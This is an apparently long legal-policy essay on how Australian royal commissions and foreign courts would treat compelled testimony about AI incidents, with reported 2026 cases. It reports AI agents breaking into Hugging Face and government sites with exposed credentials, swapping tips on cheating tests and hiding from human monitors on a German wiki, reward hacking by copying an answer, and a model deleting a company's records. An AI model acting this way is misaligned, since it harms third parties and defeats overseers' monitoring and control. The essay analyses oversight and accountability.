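An AI developer's logs could raise the same difficulty. A jury might see forty log entries from a test that produced millions. If the engineer's testimony to the commission had guided the choice of entries, her lawyer could not safely ask an investigator why they mattered, because a truthful answer might reveal what she had said.

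But the three judges relied on both this unfairness and the examiner's reckless disregard of the statute, and did not say that the unfairness alone would justify ending a prosecution. The University of Melbourne (2018) records that five of the seven judges supported the result. By comparison, a New South Wales court had declined to stop the prosecution of the man in *X7* after the High Court found his examination unlawful. It held that a prosecution should continue if the trial could still be fair and the examiner had honestly believed the questioning was lawful.

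*Strickland* also left in place a precedent that is unhelpful to the engineer. In *R v Independent Broad-Based Anti-Corruption Commissioner* (2016), the High Court held that a commission acting lawfully could compel uncharged suspects to answer questions about their suspected offences. That decision would probably cover a royal commission that questioned the engineer to find out why the hospital break-in happened. She would have a much better argument if police had asked the commission to question her because she had refused an interview, particularly if the commission then asked whatever the police wanted.

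She could also weaken her position after the hearing by voluntarily repeating her account. One of the men in *Strickland* did so in a police interview and relied on it in court. The judges thought he might not have suffered the same disadvantage as the others.

### What a trial judge could still exclude

If both the questioning and the referral were lawful, the engineer would have to rely mainly on the trial judge's power to keep her trial fair. The two dissenters in *X7*, who gave the fullest guidance on derived evidence, thought the clearest case of unfairness was using evidence that prosecutors could not have obtained or understood without the compelled answers. This is close to the Canadian test in *R v S (RJ)*, and under it the engineer would have a good argument for excluding her phone message.

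But the dissenters were interpreting a statute that required examiners to protect a fair trial, and the Royal Commissions Act imposes no such duty. They also accepted that a trial could sometimes be fair even with derived evidence, for example if that evidence came from several independent sources. Australian courts therefore partly close the gap that *Sorby* identified, mostly for people who face charges or whom officials have treated unlawfully.

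Adding derivative-use immunity to section 6DD would give the engineer a clearer right, although some judges doubt how well such a right works. In *Hamilton v Oades* (1989), Chief Justice Mason said this immunity "tends to be ineffective" because it is hard to prove that one piece of evidence came from another. LSJ reports that Justice Lee of the Federal Court had a similar concern in a more recent tax case. The alternative is to keep the testimony from investigators, which Australia has tried in its inquiries into alleged war crimes in Afghanistan.

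### How investigators separated the Afghanistan evidence

In 2016 the Inspector-General of the Australian Defence Force (IGADF) began an inquiry into rumours that Australian special forces had broken the law of armed conflict. It was a statutory inquiry, not a royal commission, and it could compel evidence. IGADF (2026) says it conducted more than 510 interviews with 423 people. Its report, delivered in November 2020, ran to about 3,000 pages and examined 57 incidents and issues.

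Witnesses had more protection than section 6DD gives. The Office of the Special Investigator's *Special Counsel* explains that neither their evidence nor anything derived from it is admissible in criminal proceedings against them. The government created the office to investigate the alleged crimes with the Australian Federal Police, and it began work on 4 January 2021. Because of this protection, its investigators had to avoid learning too much from the inquiry that had prompted their investigation.

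A separate team of government lawyers, the Special Counsel, reads the inquiry's material first and passes on only what investigators can lawfully obtain and use. The team may also check information from members of the public, because a caller might unknowingly repeat something the inquiry had forced a witness to say. The IGADF (2023) sent witnesses a message explaining what they could tell the investigators about their experience of the inquiry.

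The Australian Federal Police's *Protocols for Referrals, Information Sharing and Communications* (2024) describes further precautions. It restricts material obtained as a direct or indirect consequence of the inquiry's evidence, even if another agency now holds it. The Department of Defence keeps lists of everyone who has had access to the unredacted report. There is also a version that replaces names with codes, and a redacted public version that the restrictions do not cover. The Department of Defence (2026) has released a briefing that describes the IGADF's relationship with the criminal investigators as arm's-length.

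The Office warned that the legal review would be slow because of its size and complexity, though its description of the team gives no staff numbers. The protocols show that the review was still under way in March 2024, more than three years after the Office opened. Some of the delay would have happened anyway, because the events under investigation in Afghanistan had taken place years earlier.

The investigation led to its first charge in March 2023, against a former soldier, and the Office of the Special Investigator announced charges against another on 7 April 2026. According to The New Daily's *'Never committed a war crime'* (2026), police arrested Ben Roberts-Smith that month over the alleged murders of five unarmed detainees between 2009 and 2012. He denies the allegations. The charges show that a criminal investigation can continue after a large compulsory inquiry, but a contested trial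 would test the separation better, because defence lawyers could ask where the prosecution's evidence came from.

Separation also makes the original inquiry harder to scrutinise. Complainants alleged that the inquiry had mistreated witnesses and misused its legal powers, including derivative-use immunity. A review rejected the substance of the allegations in all 20 of its findings. The IGADF published only a summary because the full review contains evidence from the inquiry. Civil cases could also expose this material. An affidavit in the Federal Court of Australia's *Notice of Filing* shows that the Inspector-General had to resist two subpoenas in Roberts-Smith's earlier civil case.

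### Whether separation could work for AI

A royal commission into an AI incident could copy much of this arrangement, even though section 6DD does not bar derived evidence. It could decline to refer the engineer's testimony and order that nobody publish it. This would reduce the risk that a court later applied *Lee* or *Strickland* and make the engineer less afraid to answer.

In some ways the task would be easier than it was for Afghanistan. The commission might need to question a few dozen people instead of 423. Police could secure the logs before the first hearing and analyse them without waiting for lawyers to finish filtering the testimony. If they kept dated records of each search, they could later show what they had found without the engineer.

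Expert help might be harder to separate, because few people understand how a particular developer tests its agents, and both the commission and the police would want to hire them. An expert who had read the engineer's testimony could not safely advise police on which setting to examine. Each body would need its own experts, and the commission would have to record everyone who saw the testimony, which the authorities in *Strickland* failed to do.

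The public would also want to know what had happened, but a public hearing could defeat the separation, as Oliver North's case showed. The commission could question the engineer in private about what she knew, then publish its recommended safety changes and a timeline drawn from the logs. But a report that explained why she ran the test might give police the same lead as her testimony, even if it didn't name her. The commission would have to leave out the phone message, and perhaps some of her explanation, until prosecutors had decided whether to charge her.

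The delay would mostly affect the criminal case, so it would be less harmful than it first appears. Within weeks, a commission could tell developers to check their network restrictions, while police worked separately for a year or more. This is better for safety than making the commission wait for the prosecutors, but worse for the engineer, who might spend that time expecting a charge, and for the hospital if it wants to see someone punished.

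Separation looks practical for a small inquiry with private hearings and a developer whose logs are complete. It would work poorly if the logs were missing, because police would need the witnesses' help even to establish what the agents had done. Its main drawback would be the loss of evidence about what people knew. Unless the colleague came forward or police had another reason to search the engineer's phone, they would probably never find her warning, and a jury might acquit her because it did not know she had sent it.

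## Whether legal protection makes people disclose failures candidly

An engineer who messaged a colleague from her own phone to warn about a test, then ran it anyway, could probably keep the message secret by not mentioning it. Supporters of derivative-use immunity expect that she would be more likely to disclose it if nobody could use it against her, but her decision would depend on what else she could lose.

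### The engineer's choice

Suppose the royal commission asks whether she knew that the network restriction was off. If she tells the truth, police may find the message and convict her with it. She may also lose her job, or become involved in a lawsuit. If she lies, prosecutors may charge her with giving false evidence. On a simple model, she does better by being candid when

*dP* + *L* < *qF*

Here *d* is the added chance of conviction through derived evidence, *P* is the penalty for the offence, and *L* is the career and civil losses from candour. On the other side, *q* is the chance that prosecutors prove she lied, and *F* is the penalty for lying.

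The following example uses invented numbers and measures every harm to her in months of prison, so *L* is the number of months she would consider as bad as her other losses. With use immunity alone, candour adds a 20 per cent chance of a 24-month sentence, or 4.8 months on average, and *L* is one month, for a total of 5.8 months. Lying carries a 30 per cent chance of a 12-month sentence, or 3.6 months on average, so she lies. If derivative-use immunity removes the added risk of conviction completely, the expected harm from candour falls to one month and she tells the truth.

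The other rows of the table each change one assumption.

| Invented case | Candour with use immunity | Candour with derivative-use immunity | Lying | What she does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The case above | 5.8 | 1.0 | 3.6 | Lies under use immunity, candid under the stronger immunity |
| Her other losses are worth 6 months | 10.8 | 6.0 | 3.6 | Lies under both |
| Good records raise the chance of exposing a lie to 60 per cent | 5.8 | 1.0 | 7.2 | Candid under both |
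| Candour adds only a 2 per cent chance of conviction | 1.5 | 1.0 | 3.6 | Candid under both |

Derivative-use immunity therefore changes her choice only if the expected loss from lying is between *L* and *L* + *dP*. In the first case, that range is 1 to 5.8 months. If her other losses exceed 3.6 months, no protection from prosecution is enough.

Former officials doubted that prosecutors could convict anyone over the July 2026 incidents. If they are right, most of the staff involved are like the engineer in the last row. Derivative-use immunity would make little difference to them, and their employer's reaction could matter more.

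She could also say that she does not remember. Prosecutors would then have to prove that she did, which is much harder than proving that a denial was false. If they have a 5 per cent chance of proving it, her expected penalty for claiming to forget is only 0.6 months, less than for answering candidly even with derivative-use immunity. That immunity might therefore stop her from lying outright but still not get the commission its answer. A commission can make claiming to forget riskier by collecting messages before it questions anyone, but this would not help with a message that only she and the colleague know about.

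The model leaves out the many people who tell the truth on oath without working out the odds, and those who would lie to protect a friend at considerable risk to themselves. The engineer also has to believe the immunity will protect her. If her lawyer expects police to find the message anyway and persuade a court that they did not need her help, the added risk of conviction is not zero.

### Lying and forgetting at Australian inquiries

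The evidence on how witnesses behave at Australian inquiries comes mainly from individual cases. Witnesses in these cases behaved much as the model predicts, but the cases cannot show how often immunity works.

In 2020 an inquiry in Victoria tried to find out who had decided to use private security guards in the state's quarantine hotels, from which COVID-19 had spread into the community. The inquiry could compel evidence, and it questioned the premier, ministers, senior officials and a former police chief. None of them accepted that they had made the decision, and several said they did not know who had. The inquiry never identified a decision-maker. The head of the premier's department resigned after phone records showed that he had called the police chief on the day of the decision. He had not remembered the call, and he maintained that he had not told the chief of any decision.

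Those witnesses may have been honest, because a group can gradually settle on a decision that no single member makes. An AI inquiry could easily have the same trouble finding out who approved a restart. Immunity would not help if no one person made the decision, but a rule requiring a named person to approve each test might.

The Wood Royal Commission into the New South Wales police, which ran from 1994 to 1997, had better records. A corrupt detective, Trevor Haken, secretly agreed to help the commission and recorded his colleagues. Some officers denied corruption in the witness box and changed their evidence only after the commission played them recordings. In the model, the recordings raised *q* almost to 1. Use immunity had not been enough to make those officers candid before they knew what evidence the commission had.

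Queensland's Fitzgerald inquiry, which began in 1987, offered some witnesses stronger protection. Jack Herbert, who had collected and distributed bribes for corrupt police, received an indemnity from prosecution and described the system in detail. His evidence helped to convict the police commissioner, Terence Lewis, in 1991. This is probably the best Australian example of protection producing an account that investigators could hardly have got otherwise. But Herbert's protection was closer to transactional immunity than to the use immunity in section 6DD, and an indemnified witness has a motive to tell investigators what they want to hear.

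### Aviation reports before and after protection

Aviation has more systematic evidence. In December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountain near Washington after its crew misunderstood an approach instruction. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had made much the same mistake and narrowly missed the same mountain. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning had not reached TWA's.

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a reporting scheme in 1975. Pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could suspend their licences, so in 1976 NASA began receiving the reports instead. NASA removes names and other identifying details. The FAA may not use the reports for enforcement, except where they concern accidents or crimes. When it learns of a violation from another source, it generally waives the fine or suspension if the pilot reported the mistake within ten days, the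 violation was inadvertent, and the pilot has a clean recent record.

NASA has since received well over a million reports. That is a large number for a voluntary scheme, but there is no clean comparison with the period before protection, because the scheme and the protection began together. The waiver also affects which mistakes pilots report. A pilot who strays from an assigned altitude has more reason to file if a controller was watching than if nobody saw the mistake. NASA warns that the number of reports on a problem does not show how common it is. Its analysts can telephone a pilot for more detail before removing the name from the report, but they do not investigate whether each account is true.

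Denmark provides a better before-and-after comparison. A 2001 law required aviation staff to report safety incidents and promised confidentiality in return. Someone who reported within 72 hours could not face prosecution or discipline on the basis of the report, unless the incident involved an accident, sabotage or negligence caused by drink or drugs. The law also made it an offence to breach confidentiality or fail to report.

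Danish air traffic controllers filed 980 reports in the first year of the new system, up from about 15 a year before it, according to *The Creation of an Aviation Safety Reporting Culture in Danish Air Traffic Control* (2003) by Peter Majgaard Nørbjerg of Naviair, the Danish air traffic control company.

Much of that increase probably consisted of minor events that controllers would not have thought to report before. The rise in reports of aircraft coming closer together than the rules allow, from 15 to between 40 and 50, is more telling. Danish airspace is unlikely to have become three times as dangerous in a year, so controllers had probably been leaving some of these cases unreported.

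Even this figure doesn't isolate the effect of immunity, because the law also introduced confidentiality, a duty to report and a penalty for not reporting. Naviair also worked to persuade controllers to trust the system. The comparison counts reports without testing whether controllers who reported a near miss described their own part in it honestly.

Both schemes also exclude the cases most like the hospital break-in. The American protection does not cover accidents or crimes, and the Danish protection did not cover accidents. The schemes mostly collect near misses from people who did not mean to break a rule, whereas the engineer knowingly ran a test with a restriction off. An engineer who notices that an agent reached the internet and did no damage is closer to the people who use these schemes. A protected reporting scheme might well have collected the observations that OpenAI's staff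 made in May 2026, before any agent entered Hugging Face.

### Hospitals that miss most of the harm

Medical researchers have compared staff reports with independent searches of patients' records to estimate what reporting systems miss. *"Global Trigger Tool" Shows That Adverse Events in Hospitals May Be Ten Times Greater Than Previously Measured* (Classen et al., 2011) made this comparison using 795 patient records from three American hospitals. Reviewers who followed up warning signs in the records found 354 cases of harm, compared with four found through the hospitals' voluntary reporting systems.

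The inspector general of the US health department reached a similar conclusion in *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm* (2012). Doctors had identified cases of harm among a national sample of older patients. The inspector general asked the hospitals which of these their staff had reported, and estimated that the reporting systems had captured about 14 per cent. Staff had usually not thought the other cases needed to be reported.

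These studies measure omission far better than a count of reports, but they did not compare protected with unprotected staff, so they cannot show what immunity adds. Their findings suggest that fear is only one reason for silence. Legal protection will not make people report an event they do not recognise as an incident. OpenAI's leaders made a similar mistake about the agents' communication.

American apology laws are closer to section 6DD. Many states prevent patients from using a doctor's apology as evidence in a malpractice suit, in the hope that doctors will speak more openly and patients will sue less. Most of these laws protect expressions of sympathy but not admissions of fault. McMichael, Van Horn and Viscusi (2019), in *"Sorry" Is Never Enough*, examined claims against about 90 per cent of the US doctors in one specialty. They found that the laws did not generally reduce the doctors'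 liability, and that doctors who did not regularly perform surgery became more likely to be sued.

One explanation is that a patient can learn from an apology that something went wrong. The patient cannot use the apology as evidence, but can look for other evidence and sue with that. Critics see the same gap in use immunity. The study measured lawsuits, not how often or how frankly doctors apologised, so it supports the critics' concern about derived evidence but does not prove that this risk keeps people quiet.

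### How the 2026 incidents became public

The AI incidents of 2026 offer a rough test of disclosure without any immunity, but the test is incomplete because nobody can count the cases that have stayed secret.

Hugging Face, the victim of the largest incident, was the first to disclose it. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, announced that an autonomous agent system had broken into the company's servers. Hugging Face did not know which model was responsible and had already reported the intrusion to law enforcement. According to its technical report, OpenAI detected the activity on its own side on 19 July, contacted Hugging Face the next day and publicly identified its models on 21 July.

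OpenAI disclosed quickly once it had made the connection. But specialists and law enforcement were already looking for the source, so OpenAI had reason to expect that someone would trace the agents back to it. Its prompt disclosure is therefore weak evidence of what a developer does when it expects to go undetected.

Anthropic's disclosure is stronger evidence. It began searching its old test runs on 23 July, prompted by OpenAI's announcement, and had identified three incidents by the following day. It told the affected organisations on 27 July and the public on 30 July. The two organisations it had reached by then had not noticed anything, so the incidents might never have become public without the search.

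OpenAI took longer to disclose several other cases. In one, its agents had used a little-visited German programming wiki to exchange tips on cheating in tests and hiding from human monitors. According to *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026), OpenAI confirmed this only after Reuters reported it. Unnamed employees told Reuters that they had known for weeks and that executives had pressed them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that any of its lawyers had pressured employees, but this does not fully address the allegation about executives. The company also argued that the industry had no standard for disclosing such behaviour.

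After the Hugging Face break-in, two members of Congress asked OpenAI whether it knew of similar cases. One of them, Pat Ryan, said OpenAI refused to answer. But the European Commission confirmed that it had received an incident report about the wiki. Alex Bores, a member of the New York State Assembly, asked whether OpenAI had stonewalled Congress while answering the EU. If so, OpenAI disclosed information under a legal duty that it had not disclosed on request, but the Commission would not tell reporters when the report arrived.

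More cases emerged in September. After the Nightingale collective, a group of independent researchers, studied the wiki, other researchers found traces of the agents elsewhere. *OpenAI's rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say* (Nolan, 2026) describes how agents found other people's access codes online and used them to get crime statistics from an FBI site. Transluce, a research lab that studies AI oversight, identified three further incidents, which OpenAI confirmed. Slashdot's *Rogue OpenAI Agent Tried to Breach Government Site in May* (2026), a summary of press coverage, reports that Anthony Albanese complained that OpenAI had taken three months to alert Australia.

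| Case | When it happened | How it became public |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face break-in | July | The victim on 16 July; OpenAI identified its models on 21 July |
| Three Anthropic incidents | From April | Anthropic on 30 July, after searching its records |
| German wiki | About two months, including June | Reuters and independent researchers in early September; OpenAI then confirmed it |
| Fourth Anthropic incident | January | Anthropic on 9 September, after a wider search |
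| At least 12 more websites | Partly between May and July | Independent researchers by 9 September |
| Attempts on an Australian health site, a university library and Data USA | May and June | Transluce in late September; OpenAI confirmed them |
| Unexpected use of SEC and Census Bureau data | Not stated | OpenAI on 25 September, during a continuing review |

On the same day as the last disclosure in the table, Transluce reported a failed attempt to hack a US Department of Education website. ABC News' *OpenAI says its models engaged with US government websites* (2026) notes that OpenAI had found no use of the SEC's credentials and no access to non-public information there. OpenAI had also introduced a voluntary framework for disclosing such behaviour and published six reports under it.

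OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, conceded that the company had "not been as fast as we would have liked" in its disclosures. But The Irish Times' *OpenAI systems go rogue and meddle with US state sites* (2026) also reports that the incidents involving US agencies happened without the company's knowledge. A developer cannot disclose incidents it has not found, and immunity for its staff would not have helped OpenAI find these. A duty to search old test runs might have uncovered more.

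### First accounts and later ones

A company can disclose an incident without explaining it fully. In July, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, avoided journalists' questions about the Hugging Face incident, saying the investigation was continuing, and Fortune (2026) reports that the company gave no timeline for publishing more. On 28 July, OpenAI (2026) added that its models had also used exposed credentials to enter four accounts on other services, and a few more during other tests.

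The outside review in August again showed that the incident was larger than previously reported. METR found that roughly 700 agents had attacked Hugging Face over six days, whereas earlier accounts had suggested one or two. *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (Washington Examiner, 2026) also describes about 1,200 agents exchanging more than 70,000 messages and files. OpenAI may not have known the full number in July, but an outsider could not have told whether the first account was incomplete for that reason or because the company withheld information. This is one reason to let investigators question staff.

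Legal danger did not stop OpenAI from making at least one admission that could hurt it. The company's August report said that its training might have encouraged some of the behaviour behind the incident. In one case, an agent that was supposed to recreate a program broke into the original, copied the answer and received a reward for completing the task. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that Alabama's attorney general had sent OpenAI a subpoena about the incident earlier that week.

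Anthropic revised its account too. In July, it had described its incidents as closer to operational failures than to failures of alignment, meaning how well the models act as their developers intend. By September, it had concluded that the models had been reckless and had reasoned in a biased way to justify continuing. It regretted making such strong claims about what the models believed. In the later account, Anthropic also mentioned that one model had deleted records from a real company's systems, which it had left out in July.

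Anthropic's first search missed the fourth incident because it left out a set of transcripts. The company found those transcripts while gathering material for METR, then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as severe. It attributes the limits of its first analysis to its wish to disclose quickly, which is plausible, and it deserves credit for correcting the record publicly. The episode also shows that a company can volunteer an incident in good faith and still get important parts of it wrong.

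These accounts come from companies, which section 6DD would not protect, and they contain little about what particular employees knew. The 2026 record weakens the claim that developers will disclose nothing without immunity, but it does not show whether the person who approved a restart would explain that decision more honestly if they had immunity.

### Three dismissals at OpenAI

In October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The dispute bears directly on what employees risk by talking. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) covers both sides. OpenAI alleged a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found violations of clear policies on handling sensitive information. It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", but did not give more specific reasons.

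Korbak said he was told he had been fired for how he communicated with METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face incident. He said that talking to METR was his job and that nobody gave him more details. In their letter to OpenAI's safety bodies, the researchers wrote that Balesni had taken care to remove sensitive details from material before he shared it. Balesni believed the company had fired all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

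An outsider cannot tell who is right without seeing what the researchers shared. A company may legitimately punish someone for passing on secrets that an investigator did not need. But the three researchers feared that the way OpenAI had communicated about their dismissals had discouraged people from disagreeing openly about safety. Even if the dismissals were fair, an employee who is unsure what they can tell an investigator without breaching confidentiality may decide to say less.

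In the model, this raises *L*, and neither form of use immunity reduces *L* much. Section 6N makes it an offence to dismiss a witness, but it would not have covered conversations with METR either, because METR is a private organisation, not a royal commission. The section would be more useful to an employee who waited for a summons, and a duty of confidentiality to an employer does not normally excuse a witness from answering one.

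Anthropic's agreement with METR partly addresses the problem by allowing employees to share confidential information. It also gives METR access to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents for an initial eight weeks, which the parties can extend. The agreement should make employees less afraid to speak, although Anthropic could decline to renew it. David Krueger, a professor at the University of Montreal, told Nolan that groups such as METR must stay on good terms with the companies they investigate to keep their access.

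A statute could give the same permission to employees of every developer and let them use it before anyone issues a summons. That would have helped an engineer who wanted to tell an investigator about escaped agents in May. The engineer who ran the test would still have to consider the phone message, and her decision could depend on the rule on derived evidence.

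## Whether the protection would hold for overseas developers

The engineer in the hospital case has so far been in Australia, where a royal commission could order her to answer. A real engineer would more likely work in San Francisco or London, where the leading developers keep most of their technical staff, and a commission might have no way to make her testify. If she testified voluntarily, section 6DD would protect her only in Australian courts, and she might be more afraid of an American prosecutor.

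### Summoning a witness who lives abroad

A witness who stays away commits an offence only if the summons was served in the way that regulations prescribe. The Act's main provisions on summonses, as published on the Federal Register of Legislation, contain no rule for serving one in another country. Australian courts usually read a statute as applying only within Australia unless its words show otherwise. The commission's chair could issue a warrant for the engineer's arrest, but police in California would have no authority to act on it. She could probably ignore the summons safely if she had no plans to visit Australia.

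American courts might not help either. Section 1782 of title 28 of the U.S. Code lets a federal judge order a person to give evidence for use in a foreign tribunal. But in *ZF Automotive v. Luxshare* (2022), the Supreme Court limited this section to bodies that adjudicate, and a royal commission only investigates and reports. Even if a judge made the order, the section preserves any applicable privilege, so the engineer could still refuse to incriminate herself under American law.

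Section 7B of the Act lets a commission hold hearings in another country if Australia has made arrangements with that country. The commission can take evidence there on oath and use it in Australia. It must follow the other country's laws, and the section gives it no power to make anyone appear. Commissioners could question a willing engineer in San Francisco, but she could probably stop answering at any time.

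Section 7A covers a rarer arrangement, in which another country authorises an Australian commissioner to inquire into the same or closely related matters under that country's law. The commissioner would have the powers that law gave, and could use the evidence in the Australian inquiry if the two governments' arrangements allowed it. This would solve the problem of compelling evidence overseas, but the United States seems unlikely to let an Australian commissioner question the staff of its leading AI companies.

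Section 7C protects witnesses who give evidence in either of these ways, though less fully than section 6DD. It keeps their statements out of Australian courts but does not mention documents. If an engineer brought her notebook to a hearing in San Francisco, an Australian prosecutor might therefore be able to use the fact that she had produced it.

### Subsidiaries and volunteers

A developer with an Australian subsidiary is easier to reach, because the commission can serve a notice on the subsidiary. But the logs and messages would probably be on the parent company's systems. Under the Act, a recipient can withhold a document if they have an excuse that a court would accept from someone who had received a subpoena. A subsidiary with no right to its parent's files would probably have such an excuse, though it would be weaker if staff in Sydney could open those files from their laptops. The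 subsidiary also could not produce the engineer if the parent employed her.

In practice, an Australian inquiry would depend heavily on overseas developers' willingness to attend. After the Medicare breach, a Senate inquiry sent written requests to OpenAI's Sam Altman and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic, OpenAI will not attend Australian senate AI hearing on October 1* (2026), both companies said they had too little notice, and Anthropic asked for another date.

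OpenAI did appear before a different body, the federal parliament's Joint Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence, on 6 October. Pearlman (2026) reports in *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* that Altman declined to attend and that the company sent its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon.

A company that sends a witness voluntarily can choose who it sends. Kwon could apologise and describe new policies, but a safety inquiry would also want to question the people who ran the tests. The AI researcher Toby Walsh wrote that it was disappointing the committee had not asked Kwon harder questions. *Toby Walsh bruises some egos at AI committee hearing* (Brookes, 2026) reports that the committee's deputy chair, Senator Jonathon Duniam, later demanded to know why Walsh had not supplied any.

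Staff might be less willing than Kwon to travel to Australia. The two foreign managers in *X v APRA* came to help a royal commission, and the regulator then relied on their evidence to try to disqualify them. An American lawyer who had read the case might well advise the engineer not to go.

### Testimony compelled in London and used in New York

If the engineer did testify in Sydney, American prosecutors might want to use the transcript. The US Constitution might prevent this, though section 6DD would not.

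The leading case is *United States v. Allen* (2017), and the Solicitor General's *Application for a Further Extension of Time* (2018) reproduces the judgment. Anthony Allen and Anthony Conti were British citizens who worked in London for the Dutch bank Rabobank and helped prepare its submissions for LIBOR, a benchmark interest rate. In 2013 Britain's Financial Conduct Authority questioned them about manipulation of the rate, and they could have gone to prison for refusing to answer. In return for their answers, they received use immunity but not derivative-use immunity. Section 6DD offers roughly the same exchange.

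The British regulator then began a case against Paul Robson, a colleague of Allen and Conti, and gave him their testimony as part of the evidence. Robson read it over two or three days, marked it up and took about five pages of notes. The regulator soon dropped its case, and the US Justice Department charged Robson instead. He pleaded guilty and agreed to cooperate. An FBI agent passed his account on to the grand jury that charged Allen and Conti, and Robson testified at their trial in New York. The jury convicted both men on every count.

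The Second Circuit, the federal appeals court for New York, Connecticut and Vermont, reversed the convictions and dismissed the charges. It reasoned that the Fifth Amendment protects a defendant at trial, so the violation occurs when an American court uses the compelled testimony. On that view, it does not matter which government compelled the testimony or whether it did so lawfully. Prosecutors therefore had to meet the *Kastigar* standard by proving that reading the testimony had not affected Robson's evidence.

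Robson's assurance was not enough, because parts of his account had changed. For example, he had told the British regulator that he didn't really know how the bank structured bonuses. He then circled passages on bonuses in Allen's testimony, and at the trial he described the system much as Allen had.

The Justice Department warned that another government could ruin an American prosecution, accidentally or on purpose, if it questioned a suspect and published the answers. The court replied that prosecutors already face this risk from the states and from Congress, as they did in Oliver North's case. It thought prosecutors, rather than the people under investigation, should bear the risk of poor coordination with foreign authorities.

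An Australian commission could easily cause this problem by livestreaming the engineer's evidence, although Australian prosecutors could still call colleagues who had watched it. A commission that wanted to preserve an American case would therefore need to speak to the US Justice Department before holding a public hearing.

The Second Circuit refused to rehear *Allen* in November 2017, so the ruling remained the law of that circuit, but it does not bind courts elsewhere. OpenAI and Anthropic are based in San Francisco, which is in the Ninth Circuit. That court said in 1967 that involuntary statements to foreign officers were inadmissible, but in a 1987 footnote it doubted whether this rule had survived a later Supreme Court decision. Although the Second Circuit thought the doubt was mistaken, a prosecutor in California could still rely on it.

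### An American engineer in Sydney

Suppose the engineer flies to Sydney, where the commission summons her and asks whether she knew that the network restriction was off. Fear of an American prosecution would not entitle her to refuse to answer. The court in *Allen* said that the defendants had no right under the US Constitution to refuse to testify in England, and section 6A removes the Australian privilege.

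She would have a better argument if American prosecutors had already charged her. The exception in section 6A for pending charges refers only to "an offence" and "a court", whereas section 6DD names Australian courts. Her lawyer could argue that Parliament would have limited the exception in the same way if it had meant to exclude foreign charges. The commission could reply that an Australian statute normally refers to Australian offences.

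If the engineer had to answer and told the commission about her phone message, an Australian prosecutor could use the message unless a judge thought this would make the trial unfair. An American prosecutor in a court that followed *Allen* could use neither the answer nor the message without proving an independent source. The engineer may therefore be better protected in an American criminal trial than in an Australian one, even though Australia compelled her to speak.

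This advantage depends on whether an American court accepts that the engineer was compelled to testify. The Second Circuit said that testimony might count as voluntary if the witness had faced no real threat of punishment for refusing. Allen and Conti lived in Britain, but a prosecutor could argue that the engineer chose to travel to Australia. She could answer that once she was in the witness box, she faced up to two years in prison for refusing. Her case would be much weaker if she had testified by video from California, beyond the practical reach of Australian police.

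A lawyer for an American witness should insist on a summons before the witness says anything, and should probably tell her to object to incriminating questions. The objection would achieve nothing in Australia, but American courts often treat people who answer without claiming the privilege against self-incrimination as having spoken voluntarily. This advice could bring back the ritual objections that an Australian judge once called a "Gilbertian farce".

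She could not rely on *Allen* in a civil case, because the Fifth Amendment bars the use of compelled testimony only in criminal cases. If the hospital sued her in California, it could try to use the transcript there, even though section 6DD would make it inadmissible in a court in Sydney.

### Testimony compelled in the United States

The engineer might instead have to testify at home while fearing a charge in Australia. In *United States, Petitioner v. Aloyzas Balsys* (1998), the Justice Department wanted to question Balsys about his activities during the Second World War and his later entry into the United States, but he refused because he feared prosecution abroad. The U.S. Supreme Court held, by seven votes to two, that the Fifth Amendment does not allow a witness to refuse to testify for that reason. It said the answer might differ if the United States and another country cooperated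 closely enough on a prosecution.

Under *Balsys*, an Australian police investigation would not entitle the engineer to refuse to answer the Federal Trade Commission. She could still refuse if she had reason to fear an American charge, but an American immunity order would remove that ground. The order would not bind an Australian prosecutor, and section 6DD would not apply because she had not testified to an Australian royal commission. She would have to ask an Australian judge to exclude the transcript as unfair.

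This gives her a reason to care which country questions her first. If Australia does, American law may prevent both her answer and the evidence it leads to from being used against her. If the United States does, she has no guaranteed protection in an Australian court. A treaty or a statute in each country could close the gap, but the Australian Act has no such provision.

### *Saunders* and the European courts

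A developer's staff in London or Paris would rely on the European Convention on Human Rights, which guarantees a fair trial. In *Saunders v United Kingdom* (1996), the European Court of Human Rights considered how Ernest Saunders, a former chief executive of the drinks company Guinness, had been tried. Government inspectors investigating corporate fraud had compelled him to answer questions. He could have been imprisoned for up to two years for refusing, according to *Saunders vs. Ühendkuningriik* in Inimõiguste giid, an Estonian guide to human rights law. Prosecutors later presented his answers to a jury, which convicted him of 12 counts of conspiracy, false accounting and theft. He received a five-year sentence.

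The European court held that using the answers in this way had made the trial unfair. It did not object to the inspectors' questions themselves, and it distinguished compelled answers from material that exists independently of the suspect's will, such as documents that police seize under a warrant. Britain then changed its law to stop prosecutors from using compelled answers in most cases, so Allen and Conti had use immunity when the regulator questioned them in 2013.

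If British prosecutors charged an engineer after she had testified in Sydney, *Saunders* would probably keep her answers out of the trial. In that case the same state compelled the answers and brought the prosecution, but a trial can be just as unfair if another state asked the questions. The phone message is less protected, because she wrote it before anyone compelled her to speak. A European court might well treat it as independent material, even if police learned of it from her testimony.

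The table assumes that the engineer answered under a summons in Sydney.

| Later case against her | Her answer | Her phone message, found because of it |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal trial in Australia | Barred | Allowed, unless a judge excludes it as unfair |
| Civil claim in Australia | Barred | Generally allowed |
| US criminal trial in a court that follows *Allen* | Barred | Barred without an independent source |
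| US civil claim | Generally allowed | Generally allowed |
| Criminal trial in Britain or the EU | Probably barred | Probably allowed |

### South Australia's royal commission

Australia already has a royal commission into AI, but it is unlikely to test these rules. South Australia announced it in early August 2026, before the Medicare breach became public. The South Australian Government (2026) appointed Iain Ross, an economist and former Federal Court judge, as chair. The other commissioners are Kate Pounder, who used to run the Tech Council of Australia, and Christopher Manning, an AI researcher at Stanford University.

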